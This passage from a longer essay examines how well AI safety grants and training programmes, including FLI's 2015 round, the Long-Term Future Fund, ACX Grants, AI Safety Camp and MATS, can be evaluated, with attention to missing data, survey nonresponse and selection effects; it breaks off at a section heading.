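People started to select from the list as soon as it came out. In its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute highlighted eight projects, including Bostrom's centre, Webb's study of the automated economy and Heather Roff's project on keeping AI-driven weapons under human control. Business Insider's *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding* also picked out all three. One of the institute's eight is not named, but was probably Paul Christiano's project on human oversight. By the end of 2016 the institute had credited papers to five of the eight highlighted projects (63%) and to 13 of the other 29 (45%), but with such small numbers the difference could easily be chance.

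Later writers use hindsight to choose what to mention. *Timeline of AI safety* includes the launch of AI Impacts in its highlights for 2014, though neither the institute's announcement nor Business Insider had singled it out. An author who worked backwards from today's well-known names would probably mention AI Impacts, Bostrom, Christiano, Evans and Russell. An account of only those five makes the round look like the beginning of much of modern AI safety and makes every recipient look important.

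They are five of the 37 grants, or 14%, and appear on the full list beside projects on automated trading in financial markets, legal liability for robots and the security of machine-learning software. The full list looks more like an attempt to find out what computer scientists, lawyers, economists and philosophers could each contribute to a very young field than like a set of brilliant predictions. This is closer to what the funders intended. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015 that it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter, and it welcomed the variety.

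The 14% isn't a success rate either, because research can be useful without becoming famous. If Platzer's work made it easier to prove that an aircraft's control system is safe, it could prevent accidents without appearing in a history of AI safety. Some of the five were also famous before they applied. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, so his reputation can't be due to the grant.

Early promise can also be a poor guide to later importance, as two of the least productive grants by the institute's count show. Christiano's project was about AI systems that act as a human overseer would want without needing approval for every step. The institute credited it with no papers by the end of 2016. In June 2017, two months after Open Philanthropy's review, Christiano was the lead author of a paper that showed how to train AI systems on people's comparisons of their behaviour. The method became a foundation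 of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Long Ouyang's grant was for software that writes programs from a user's examples or requirements. Ouyang complained that such software interpreted requests too literally. If someone asked for a word starting with "a", it might return just "a". The institute credited Ouyang with no papers either. In 2022 Ouyang was the lead author of OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback to follow instructions and a direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

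Both grants would have scored zero in a count of the round's papers in early 2017. They would rank near the top if judged by the grantees' later careers, but that may give the grants too much credit. Christiano and Ouyang did this later work at OpenAI, using methods different from those in their proposals. The grants might have kept them working on how to get machines to do what people mean, or might have made no difference. People still disagree about whether training with human feedback has made AI safer overall or mainly made it easier to sell.

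Some early praise now looks too generous. One of the papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's grant presented logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its report for 2016 that accounting for logical induction "can revolutionize agent-modeling fields like economics and game theory". Almost ten years later, there is little sign of such a change in economics.

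The names of Dewey's 13 projects are not public, and they might have included both Christiano's and Ouyang's, or neither. If the names were published, someone could compare the later records of those 13 teams with those of the other 24 to find out whether Dewey's judgments held up better than the paper counts did, and whether an informed funder can recognise important work after 18 months.

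## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants of 2018 and 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund used donations from individuals and larger funders to make small grants for work that might protect humanity's long-term future. Much of this work was on AI safety. The fund opened in 2017 and announced its closure in August 2026. By then it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. An outsider tried to grade each grant from two of the early rounds, which Open Philanthropy had not done for most of the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants.

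In November 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers received more than 50 applications and made five grants worth $95,500, but ran out of time to assess many applications that looked promising (Long-Term Future Fund, *November 2018*, 2018). In April 2019 the fund recommended 23 more grants, worth $923,150 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that had to approve the payments, paid for 21 of them, according to the final list in *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Private donors paid for the other two, one that the Centre had turned down and one that it was still considering.

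The managers recommended 28 grants, and the fund paid for 26 of them. The other two should be included when judging the managers' choices, but not when judging what donors' money achieved.

Not all of the grants were for AI safety. One paid for a doctoral student's research on AI systems that avoid side effects, but others paid for a meeting on biological risks and for copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific thinking to give as prizes at mathematics olympiads. A success rate for these rounds therefore measures how well one funder chose speculative projects, only some of which were in AI safety.

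### What an outsider could find

For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, the researcher Nuño Sempère searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 for traces of each grantee. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempère kept the searches brief because he was aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He also wanted to find out how far someone could get with almost no outside help. He had the fund's published reasons for each grant but not the applications.

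| Sempère's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempère left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. He did not want to grade people using things they had told him before anyone had mentioned an evaluation. This was fair to them, but the five grants may not be typical, since he presumably knew their recipients better than the others. Such overlaps are common in a field this small. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the evaluation, had received two of the 28 grants.

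Sempère published his reasoning for two of the grades, one of which was for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempère put the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents if Miles's other supporters shared the credit, and thought either would be cheap. He graded the grant "more successful than expected", but said it was still uncertain whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

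Some evidence on that point has appeared since. In a 2024 forum discussion, one commenter knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. In the fund's report on grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described the impact of Miles's outreach as surprisingly large. The fund gave him another $121,575, even though he had recently gone a year without releasing a video. The fund is not a neutral judge of a grant it chose to renew, but this grade seems to have held up.

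The other published grade was for Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and in reasoning well. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, received $50,000. Sempère, who is not Russian, found the hub difficult to judge, so he wrote to Matyuhin. Matyuhin said that the grant had kept Kocherga going until 2020, and that it had then become financially independent and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week and 100 or more registrations. Sempère thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier, and graded it "as successful as expected".

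The evidence is mostly that the hub survived and stayed busy, according to the person who ran it. That is a reasonable basis for saying that the grant did what the fund hoped, but a much weaker one for saying that it made the long-term future any safer.

### A range instead of a single rate

If "as successful as expected" counts as a success, 11 of the 17 grants with known outcomes succeeded, or 65%. This figure excludes the six grants about which Sempère found very little. Excluding them biases the figure unless they succeeded about as often as the others, but a project that achieved nothing is probably harder to find online than one that went well.

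One way to avoid guessing is to calculate worst-case and best-case bounds, counting every unknown outcome as a failure for the first and as a success for the second. If the known grades are right, the true rate lies between the two.

| Grants counted | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 that Sempère assessed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All 28, including the five he left out | 11 of 28 (39%) | 22 of 28 (79%) |
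| The 23, weighted by money | 41% | 76% |

These ranges are wide, but they show that successes among the 23 grants were at most twice as visible as failures. In the worst case, Sempère found all 11 successes and 6 of the 12 failures. When Hobbhahn was recalling ambitious projects from memory, successes could easily have been sixteen times as visible. Sempère searched only briefly for each grantee, but he started from a complete list, which limited how much the missing failures could mislead him.

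The range by money is wider because the unknown grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest. The biggest grant in either round, $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, accounts for more than half of the gap between 41% and 76%. It must be among the six unknowns, because neither the other rows of the table nor the five omitted grants could include it and still match their stated totals. The center was well known, so the difficulty was presumably working out what an unrestricted donation had changed there.

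The bounds account for missing grades but not for errors in the grades Sempère gave. If he was too generous to two of the 11 successes, the range for the 23 grants falls to between 39% and 65%. The bounds also apply only to these two rounds. Commenters told Sempère that the fund had changed a good deal by 2021, and it changed more afterwards.

Sempère summarized the results as "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than even the worst case for the grants he assessed. He did not show how he got this figure. He might have counted both the unknown and the omitted grants as failures, which gives 39% of the 28 grants and 33% of their money. The figure would then be a minimum. Or he might have counted only the grants that beat expectations as successes, which gives 6 of the 17 known outcomes, or 35%. It would then be an estimate of how often a grant turned out better than expected.

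The difference matters because readers took the figure as the main result and drew conclusions from it. Sempère found the figure "intuitively disappointing", though he thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One commenter instead thought results this good meant the fund was not taking enough risks.

### Silent grantees and modest expectations

At first Sempère was inclined to treat a lack of information about a grantee as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. Anyone who grades projects from search results will therefore wrongly conclude that some grantees produced nothing.

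This makes the worst case look too pessimistic. The best case is probably too optimistic, though, because a grantee can produce something that isn't any good, and people tend to publicise their best results. If two of the six unknown grants succeeded, the success rate for the 23 is 57%. If four did, it is 65%. Replies from six grantees could have replaced the range with a single number, but Sempère had decided that contacting people would make the project much more expensive.

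The grades also measure how a project compared with the fund's expectations, not how much good it did. A workshop would be graded "as successful as expected" if the fund hoped it would help thirty people choose a career and it did. A research project that might have solved a central problem in AI alignment but made only useful progress could be graded "not as successful as hoped for" and still have done far more good than the workshop.

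One commenter asked whether Sempère meant the fund's expectations, his own, or those people have for such donations in general. Sempère replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's published reasons, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. So the 65% is closer to the share of projects that delivered what they promised. Another commenter pointed out that the table is consistent with a single grant, possibly even one of the disappointments, producing 99% of the total impact.

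Of the 17 known outcomes in the table, six were better than the fund expected and six were worse, so its forecasts were not obviously too optimistic or too pessimistic. But a funder can forecast accurately and still choose poor projects, if it correctly expects them to achieve little.

Sempère also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Individual researchers mostly did well, and conferences and workshops generally took place as planned. He was more cautious about his impression that the less successful researchers had vaguer plans, because he might have judged a plan vague only after seeing it fail. Denrell described a similar habit of calling a gamble reckless once it has lost.

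### The private grades

Sempère wrote a longer version that reviewed each grantee. He shared it with some of the fund's managers, several of whom found it at least somewhat useful, but he did not publish it. He thought that many grantees would find a public grade unwelcome, stressful or unfair. Someone who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a negative review might lead other people to treat them worse. Most of these grantees had taken a sensible risk that happened not to pay off. Sempère's judgments were also fairly speculative, and a mistake could do lasting damage to the grantee.

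These are good reasons, especially since so many grantees were individuals early in their careers rather than established institutions. But readers still get a success rate with little idea of what counts as success. Soon after the evaluation appeared, a commenter objected that a rate of 30 to 40% isn't very informative to people who can't see which projects Sempère classified as failures. They can't tell whether the rate is good or bad for a fund of this kind, or compare it with another funder's record, since that funder's evaluator may have used a different standard.

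The two grades that Sempère explained, for Miles and Kocherga, were both successes. This is understandable, since Miles was a public figure, Matyuhin was asked for permission, and few people would want to be the example of a failure. But although the evaluation covers a complete list of grants, it describes two successes in detail and no failures, so readers can learn what Sempère considered good enough but not what he considered too little.

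Someone who had read the private version thought that it contained few surprises, and that regular readers of the two forums could guess roughly the same grades from the list of names. Well-informed people may already have known how the projects had gone, or a quick search of those forums may mostly measure a grantee's reputation there. Nobody else can check which explanation is right without the grades.

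### Grants missing from later reports

Sempère's exercise would be harder to repeat on the fund's later grants. In July 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced that the fund would no longer require grantees to appear in its public reports. Only two of 34 grantees asked for no public report in the second half of that year, according to Bergal and colleagues. But the fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 omits 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total. In the next report, published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues omitted 13 grantees, who received about $530,000 in total, and withheld the names of another 25, who received about $790,000.

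Sempère searched for people's names, which would not work for the 38 grantees who were omitted or unnamed in the 2024 report. The fund paid out 141 grants in that period. If those 38 grantees received one grant each, the lowest and highest possible success rates would be 27 percentage points apart, even if the outcomes of all the other grants were known.

Asya Bergal defended the change in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), on leaving as chair. Bergal thought optional reporting had given the fund access to better grants, and that making good grants mattered more for this fund than contributing to public knowledge, but acknowledged "room for disagreement on that". By Bergal's figures, 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it did not report publicly.

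Linchuan Zhang, the 2024 report's main author, had become more doubtful about anonymous grants. Anonymity was originally meant to protect people who had sensitive personal reasons for privacy or who worked on dangerous information. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for it only because having a public funder can be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed.

The hidden grants may have been no worse than the public ones. Zhang thought that one anonymous grant, for research on the security of new biotechnology, might have been the fund's most valuable biosecurity grant of the year.

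Even for the public grants, these reports mostly describe what the fund paid for and why, because managers usually write them before the work is finished. Zhang and colleagues chose seven grants that they found interesting and that covered a wide range of work, and wrote a separate paragraph on outcomes for three of them. One student had produced several publications and received offers from four of six doctoral programmes. A $1,500 grant for computing time had led to a paper showing that AI systems trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't reliably follow them on hard ones. The third was supposed to turn existing research into conference papers. Two papers were online, but neither had yet appeared at a conference or in a journal.

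Bergal's article names seven recipients of grants that looked "great" in hindsight, including Miles and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023 alone, so a list of successes like this one can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### The $100,000 video game

A year later, the most widely discussed outcome of any of the fund's grants was a failure. In July 2022 the fund had given Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, found no mention of the game except on the fund's own website. The company had released only one game, a city-building simulator from 2020, and had since abandoned it.

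Nicolae argued that the grant would have been a poor use of money even if the company had finished the game, because Miles had already explained the problem in two popular videos. Nicolae also claimed to have found "numerous other cases, many even worse", including researchers who had published no papers and video makers who had made barely any videos, but did not list these cases.

The manager who had assessed the application replied that the grant was "bad in-retrospect" and that they probably wouldn't make it again. They had approved it when money was abundant, partly because of FTX, and good projects were hard to find. They also said that most early-stage ventures end this way, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time.

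Other people from the fund added that the company had received the money all at once. They said the fund could sometimes reclaim a grant if progress was unsatisfactory, but was reluctant to do so unless what counted as satisfactory had been agreed in advance. One of them believed that the company had put in the hours it had promised.

Several commenters objected that Nicolae had cherry-picked the example. It is indeed very weak evidence about the fund as a whole. The grant was about 1% of the $9.1 million the fund gave in the year to March 2023, and someone looking for an embarrassing failure among hundreds of speculative grants was bound to find one.

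One commenter distinguished whether a game or a video would reach many people from whether it would be made at all, two questions that defenders of the grant had tended to treat as one. Reach is hard to predict, so a funder should expect many disappointments of that kind, but it should be much easier to predict whether the game will exist. If many grantees never made what they were paid to make, the fund might have been poor at checking applicants, and the usual defence of risky grants wouldn't apply. The commenter asked for an analysis of a sample of grants selected to favour neither successes nor failures.

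The discussion also showed how hard it would have been to judge what the game had achieved if it had come out. A second person from the fund brought up an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, one of the most popular games on the subject, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. This person didn't know of anyone who had started working on AI safety because of it, and took that as a reason to doubt that such games were worth funding. The manager who had approved the grant knew several people who had picked up ideas about AI safety from the paperclip game, and guessed that it would have been worth more than $100,000. The two disagreed about whether it had achieved anything, even though they had similar jobs and access to similar information.

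Someone who had studied EA Funds for an essay competition in 2022 wrote that it had never published an assessment of its past grants. When another commenter linked to Sempère's evaluation, the writer was surprised to learn that it existed. So even a person looking for evidence of how these grants had turned out had missed the main source.

### What the fund published before it closed

The fund had more information than it released. Grantees sent progress reports every six months, and during the dispute a member of the fund's staff offered to compare Nicolae's unpublished examples with those reports. The same person said that the fund had commissioned some evaluations of past grants but had been unhappy with the results, and that better evaluations should be a priority for the second half of 2024. A year earlier, the fund had said that it was evaluating its grants for people learning new skills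 and hoped to share figures within months.

None of these evaluations seems to have appeared. Around the end of 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published a fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors what more money would buy. The list doesn't specify which were accepted and contains no results. There appears to be nothing on outcomes from 2025.

The Long-Term Future Fund's August 2026 closure announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gives no success rate either. Its author explained that the managers wanted to do other work, and reasonably argued that a new team should not inherit the name because the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. The people best able to say how the old grants turned out were therefore moving on before anyone had published a full account.

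EA Funds called the Long-Term Future Fund "highly impactful" when it introduced the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It gave the number of grants and their total value, but not how many had succeeded. An outside organisation, Giving What We Can, had recommended the old fund to donors in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), but acknowledged that it had limited access to relevant information, partly because the fund had not been set up with such an evaluation in mind.

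The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports that assess its impact, starting by the end of 2026, and to include private grants in the totals without naming them. It has warned donors to expect little or nothing from most of its grants. Giving What We Can intends to evaluate the fund in early 2027, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). The fund's oldest grants will be only a few months old by then, whereas Sempère waited at least two years before grading the grants he evaluated.

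## Follow-up surveys of grantees and trainees

Sempère graded the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees mostly from what he could find online. A funder can also ask every grantee how the project went. This turns up work that no search would find, but some grantees never answer. Such non-response can bias a success rate in the same way as the outcomes Sempère couldn't find.

### ACX Grants after one year and after three

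Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started ACX Grants in 2021 to fund promising projects of almost any kind. The first projects funded included a deworming drug, lawsuits over the treatment of chickens and a little AI safety work.

In autumn 2022 Alexander published updates from 40 projects. Grantees rated their own progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. Seven projects had no published rating, at least four of them because the grantee wanted privacy. Among the other 33 projects, 24 grantees rated themselves above 5, four at 5, and five below 5.

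Between 60% and 78% of the projects were ahead of expectations, depending on how the seven unknowns were doing. Sempère had put only 6 of his 17 known outcomes, or 35%, in that category, but he was assessing a different funder's projects and grading other people's work, while the ACX grantees were grading their own. Alexander thought the grantees might be exaggerating, might have been too modest when they applied, or might really have done better than expected. He thought the most important result of his programme might be the much larger grants that several of them had just received from the FTX Future Fund, but FTX collapsed soon afterwards.

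A year was also too early to judge how the projects would turn out. Sempère, himself one of the 40, gave Metaforecast, his search engine for forecasts, 8 out of 10. By 2025 it was online but only occasionally maintained, and its new dashboards had not become popular. A team writing software to check the designs of drug trials gave itself 10 out of 10, but later dropped the project and switched to AI safety research when GPT-4 came out.

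Alexander compiled the 2022 list from the updates people sent, so any grantee who ignored the request would be missing from it. The fact that all 40 projects on the list had sent an update therefore doesn't show that every grantee responded.

The next round, Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), covers the same 40 projects and 33 more from a second set of grants in 2024. Seventeen of the 73 sent no update, including 13 of the 40 older projects (33%) and 4 of the 33 newer ones (12%). Alexander also did not get an update from an eighteenth because of a mix-up. Some of the silence was accidental, since many grantees told him his request had gone to their spam folder.

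Alexander looked up many of the silent projects himself. Going by his notes and one reader's comment, seven had kept going or produced something, four had faded, closed or been set aside, and there was no recent news of the other six. The seven included a model of global disasters and the Good Science Project, which campaigns for better federal science funding and which Alexander counted among his most impressive grantees. The reader explained that the model's researcher had left the organisation and that the work had led to a peer-reviewed paper.

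Some respondents openly reported failure. One researcher found the project harder than expected and returned the money. Another had hoped to influence how the World Health Organization chooses flu strains for vaccines, but concluded that this wasn't feasible.

The 2022 self-ratings offer a rough check on whether the grantees who went silent were making poor progress. Grantees had rated 11 of the 13 older projects that they later stopped reporting on, and those ratings averaged 6.1, compared with 7.0 for the other 22 projects. With so few projects the gap could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if struggling grantees are less likely to reply.

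### The AI projects and Alexander's verdict

Seven of the 73 grants were for AI safety or closely related work. Three of the seven recipients sent no update in 2025, a higher share than among the other projects, but Alexander found all three. Luca De Leo, who got a grant to start in AI safety research, was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, was active but seemed to need money urgently. The Tarbell Fellowship for journalists who cover AI had finished its first class, although Alexander couldn't find the programme he had paid for.

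The other four grants achieved roughly what they were meant to. A graduate student became a professor and now leads AI safety research, a workshop took place, and two grants went to an Australian lobbying group now called Good Ancestors. Six of the seven grants therefore delivered more or less what Alexander paid for, and Tarbell may have as well. That rate is high, but it only measures whether grantees delivered what they were funded to do, and most of these grants had modest aims.

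At least two other grantees moved into AI safety from unrelated projects. One was the drug-trial team, and the other was a political candidate who lost an election and joined an AI policy think tank. Both come from the other 66 grants, so counting them as successes would require adding all 66 to the denominator.

Good Ancestors accounts for most of the claimed impact on AI. It gave evidence to the Australian Senate, and Alexander credits it with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. He thought its achievements made up for much of the cost of the whole programme. He also worried that lobbyists might be better than scientists at sounding successful, a problem for any survey in which grantees describe their own results.

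The two sets of grants cost about $3 million in total. To judge whether the money was well spent, Alexander began with the startups among his grantees, which he valued at about $50 million together. An early investor might have owned 5% of that, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants were for startups, so if the other four-fifths, which were charitable, did equally well, they were "worth" another $10 million.

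This calculation correctly counts failed startups at roughly zero, but it relies on the assumption that the charities did as well as the startups, which is what it was supposed to test. Alexander treated the result only as a rough check. He concluded that the case for continuing was not obvious, but he was leaning towards another round.

### How much silence can hide

Suppose a training programme has 100 former participants. Sixty reply to a survey, and 48 of those (80%) work in AI safety. If none of the 40 who didn't reply work in the field, the true share is 48%. If all of them do, it is 88%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of people whose outcome is unknown, here 40 percentage points.

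The programme knows the names of the 40 people who didn't reply, so it can look them up without sending another survey. If it finds current jobs for 30 of them, and 12 of those jobs are in AI safety, then 60 of the 100 are known to work in the field and 10 are unaccounted for. The true share is therefore between 60% and 70%, so the original survey's 80% was too high.

Public profiles can be out of date or vague. The programme can check for this by also looking up the 60 people who replied and comparing their profiles with their answers. If the search is wrong about a tenth of respondents, it will probably be wrong about at least a tenth of non-respondents, since people who ignore surveys may also neglect their profiles.

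### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into small teams to work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from the company Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) estimated how many researchers had joined AI safety who would not have done so without the camp.

A survey of people from every camp drew 24 replies, from about 10% of the 249 participants. Four of the 24, or 17%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

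The 10% who replied were not a random sample. Arb Research named Gavin Leech, one of its own co-founders, as a typical example of those who called the camp pivotal. The company disclosed that both its directors had attended the camp, and said that Holton had investigated independently. Leech's answer may be accurate, but someone with such close ties to the people running a survey is much more likely to fill it in.

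If none of the 225 participants who didn't respond owed their career to the camp, its success rate was 4 in 249, or 1.6%. If all of them did, it was 92%. That range is too wide to be useful, and Holton and Yagudin didn't rely on the survey. They looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which had all taken place online and long enough ago for careers to have developed.

Twenty-one of the 101 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course after attending. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

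The choice of method greatly affects whether the camp looks like good value. The camp planned to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. Each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000 at a rate of 5% to 10%. The cost could be as low as $3,600 at the survey's 17%, or as high as $187,000 at 1.6%. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund was paying about $53,000 for a year of retraining in AI safety.

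Only one of the 24 survey respondents had left AI safety. Holton and Yagudin also looked up participants' publications, whether or not they had replied to the survey, so this search included people who had left. But it couldn't distinguish someone who gave up on the field from someone who works in AI policy and doesn't publish. Holton and Yagudin suggested further research on why some participants never moved into AI safety.

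### MATS and its alumni

MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, got a much better response when it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, with 72 of them (46%) replying. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment research, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. Independent research could range from a well-funded year of work to a few evenings a week during a job search.

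About 16 respondents were doing something else, so the survey did reach some people who had drifted away. One alumnus had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt that it was worthwhile. Another wrote that the programme had made them feel they had no place in the field. The survey can't show how many of the 85 or so people who didn't reply had similar experiences.

| Survey | Replied | Result among those who replied | Worst case | Best case |
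|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp: camp was pivotal | 24 of 249 | 17% | 2% | 92% |
| AI Safety Camp: works in AI safety or has a side project in it | 24 of 249 | 71% | 7% | 97% |
| MATS, 2024: does alignment research | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |

A correction to the MATS report offers a small clue about the alumni who did not respond. One of the 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). Two more alumni doing such work replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics. MATS left them out because it was also leaving out other late replies, and adding only those two would have been misleading. Survey researchers sometimes use late replies as a guide to the people who never reply, so comparing all the late replies with the early ones could have shown whether the 78% was too high.

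MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It gives no response rate in its analysis, but it counted 446 fellows in total when it later advertised its summer 2026 programme, so the rate was probably about 28% or a little higher. MATS warns that the survey was voluntary and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. In a companion analysis, MATS (2026) recommends using the results only as an upper bound.

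That warning is more useful than the percentages, which are inconsistent. In the results table, at least 83% of respondents from every cohort work at AI safety organisations, but the summary below it gives a range of 50% to 80% or more.

Christopher Clay, an outsider, looked people up instead of surveying them. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed 647 online profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and called the figure directional. Several readers were surprised that it was so high.

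Clay's sample leaves out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS's 2024 survey found that 78% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and MATS tells applicants the figure is about 80%. People who left the field are less likely both to answer a survey and to list a fellowship, so Clay's figure and the survey's could easily be too high for much the same reason, despite the apparent agreement among sources.

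A search that starts from a programme's own list of participants would avoid this problem. In 2024 MATS said it was researching where all its alumni worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. It said it would share the results separately.

Adding up the achievements of several programmes also risks counting the same people twice. Clay found that 139 of the 647, or 21%, had done at least one other fellowship, and that nine people had gone directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, appears in both programmes' records. One MATS alumnus said that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and AI Safety Camp participants listed it among the projects they had joined with people they met at the camp. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a total that credits Apollo to each of them would count it twice.

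### Who gets in

Even a perfect survey of former participants wouldn't show what a programme had achieved, because the programme's reviewers try to admit people who are likely to succeed. Suppose 80 of 100 participants go on to work in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so anyway, so the programme has added 20 people to the field. Suppose also that 30% of rejected applicants end up in AI safety. Comparing 80% with 30% would give the impression that the programme added 50 people, but 30 of those are explained by reviewers choosing applicants who were already more likely to enter the field.

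About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers. MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. Applicants with such a reference already know someone in the field, and some would surely have entered it without the programme.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, has argued that the alternatives are worse than this suggests. When the programme was accepting about 15% of applicants, he wrote that many of those it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better. He thought their realistic alternative was to apply for funding, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails. If so, the programme might help even strong applicants a good deal. The many capable people it rejected would also make a good comparison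 group.

Selection can mislead a programme about its own admissions process, too. Across three cohorts, a standard coding test helped predict who got into MATS but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. The 2026 analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. This may be right, but mentors only rated the people who got in. Most applicants with poor scores were rejected, and those admitted presumably had other strengths that compensated. So the test could predict performance quite well among all applicants and still look useless among the few admitted.

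Alexander was disappointed to find that grantees with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups. One of his best results came from Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology to improve animal welfare. Its founder had been to Yale and worked at Google, and Open Philanthropy was already funding it, so Alexander was puzzled that it still seemed to need more money. Backing people with such credentials raises a funder's success rate, but they are also the most likely to find money elsewhere.

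One reader suggested that the grantmaker ask the applicants he had rejected whether they had made progress without his money. Their answers would give him some idea of how many good projects he had missed. They would also show whether the qualities he associates with success were just as common among the rejected applicants who failed. The most useful replies would come from applicants who narrowly missed out, since they should resemble the weakest grantees in most ways except the grant. Researchers in other fields have made this kind of comparison.

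Rejected applicants would probably reply at a lower rate than the people in any of the surveys above, because they have no obligation to the funder. Those with a success to report would enjoy replying most. Alexander would therefore have to look up many of the applicants himself, starting from his list of applications.

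## Research agendas that were dropped

A research agenda, a line of research with shared aims or methods, is much harder to trace than a grant, which has a name, a sum and a date attached. An agenda may be spread over several papers and groups, often nobody is formally in charge, and people who lose interest don't have to tell anyone.

The best public record of dropped agendas is the Shallow reviews of technical AI safety, a yearly survey that a team from Arb Research began in 2023. In the first edition, the compilers complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed, what relates to what". They also wrote that the field's agendas had changed completely in five years, unless one defined an agenda very loosely. If so, almost everything AI safety researchers were doing in 2018 had stopped or turned into something else by 2023, and there was no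 obvious place to look up what had happened to it.

### How the compilers work

An agenda was included in the 2023 list of AI safety agendas if the compilers had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. They warned that the list probably contained more than ten mistakes. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), they started from that list and added work from conference papers and forum posts. They described their test for inclusion as "vibes" and spent about an hour on each entry.

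Arb Research spent about two hours on each of some 70 agendas for its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The team collected more than 3,000 links, which a language model sorted before people went through them by hand. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. The final review has about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023.

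All three editions list current research, so they include only agendas that are still active. They also leave out governance and anything private, and Arb Research acknowledges that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind that someone can already write a paper about. If two people pursue an idea for six months and give up before writing anything down, the idea will probably not appear in any edition.

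The compilers partly make up for this with two extra lists. One is for agendas or groups with no public output that year, and the other, which they call the graveyard, is for work they know to be inactive. According to *Methodology*, which explains how the team put together the 2025 edition, they checked with people from most of these agendas in case they had missed something.

Readers catch some of the remaining errors. Someone from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, pointed out that the 2025 edition had given three of the company's papers invented titles and listed a critique that didn't exist. The entry now has the right titles. Steven Byrnes, who studies whether AI could have something like human social instincts, noticed that he was on the 2023 list but not the 2024 one, though he was still working on the same problem. The compilers put him back.

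Both corrections came from people who were still active and had an interest in their own entries. If the compilers make a mistake about a dropped agenda, there may be no one left who cares enough to tell them.

### Two graveyards

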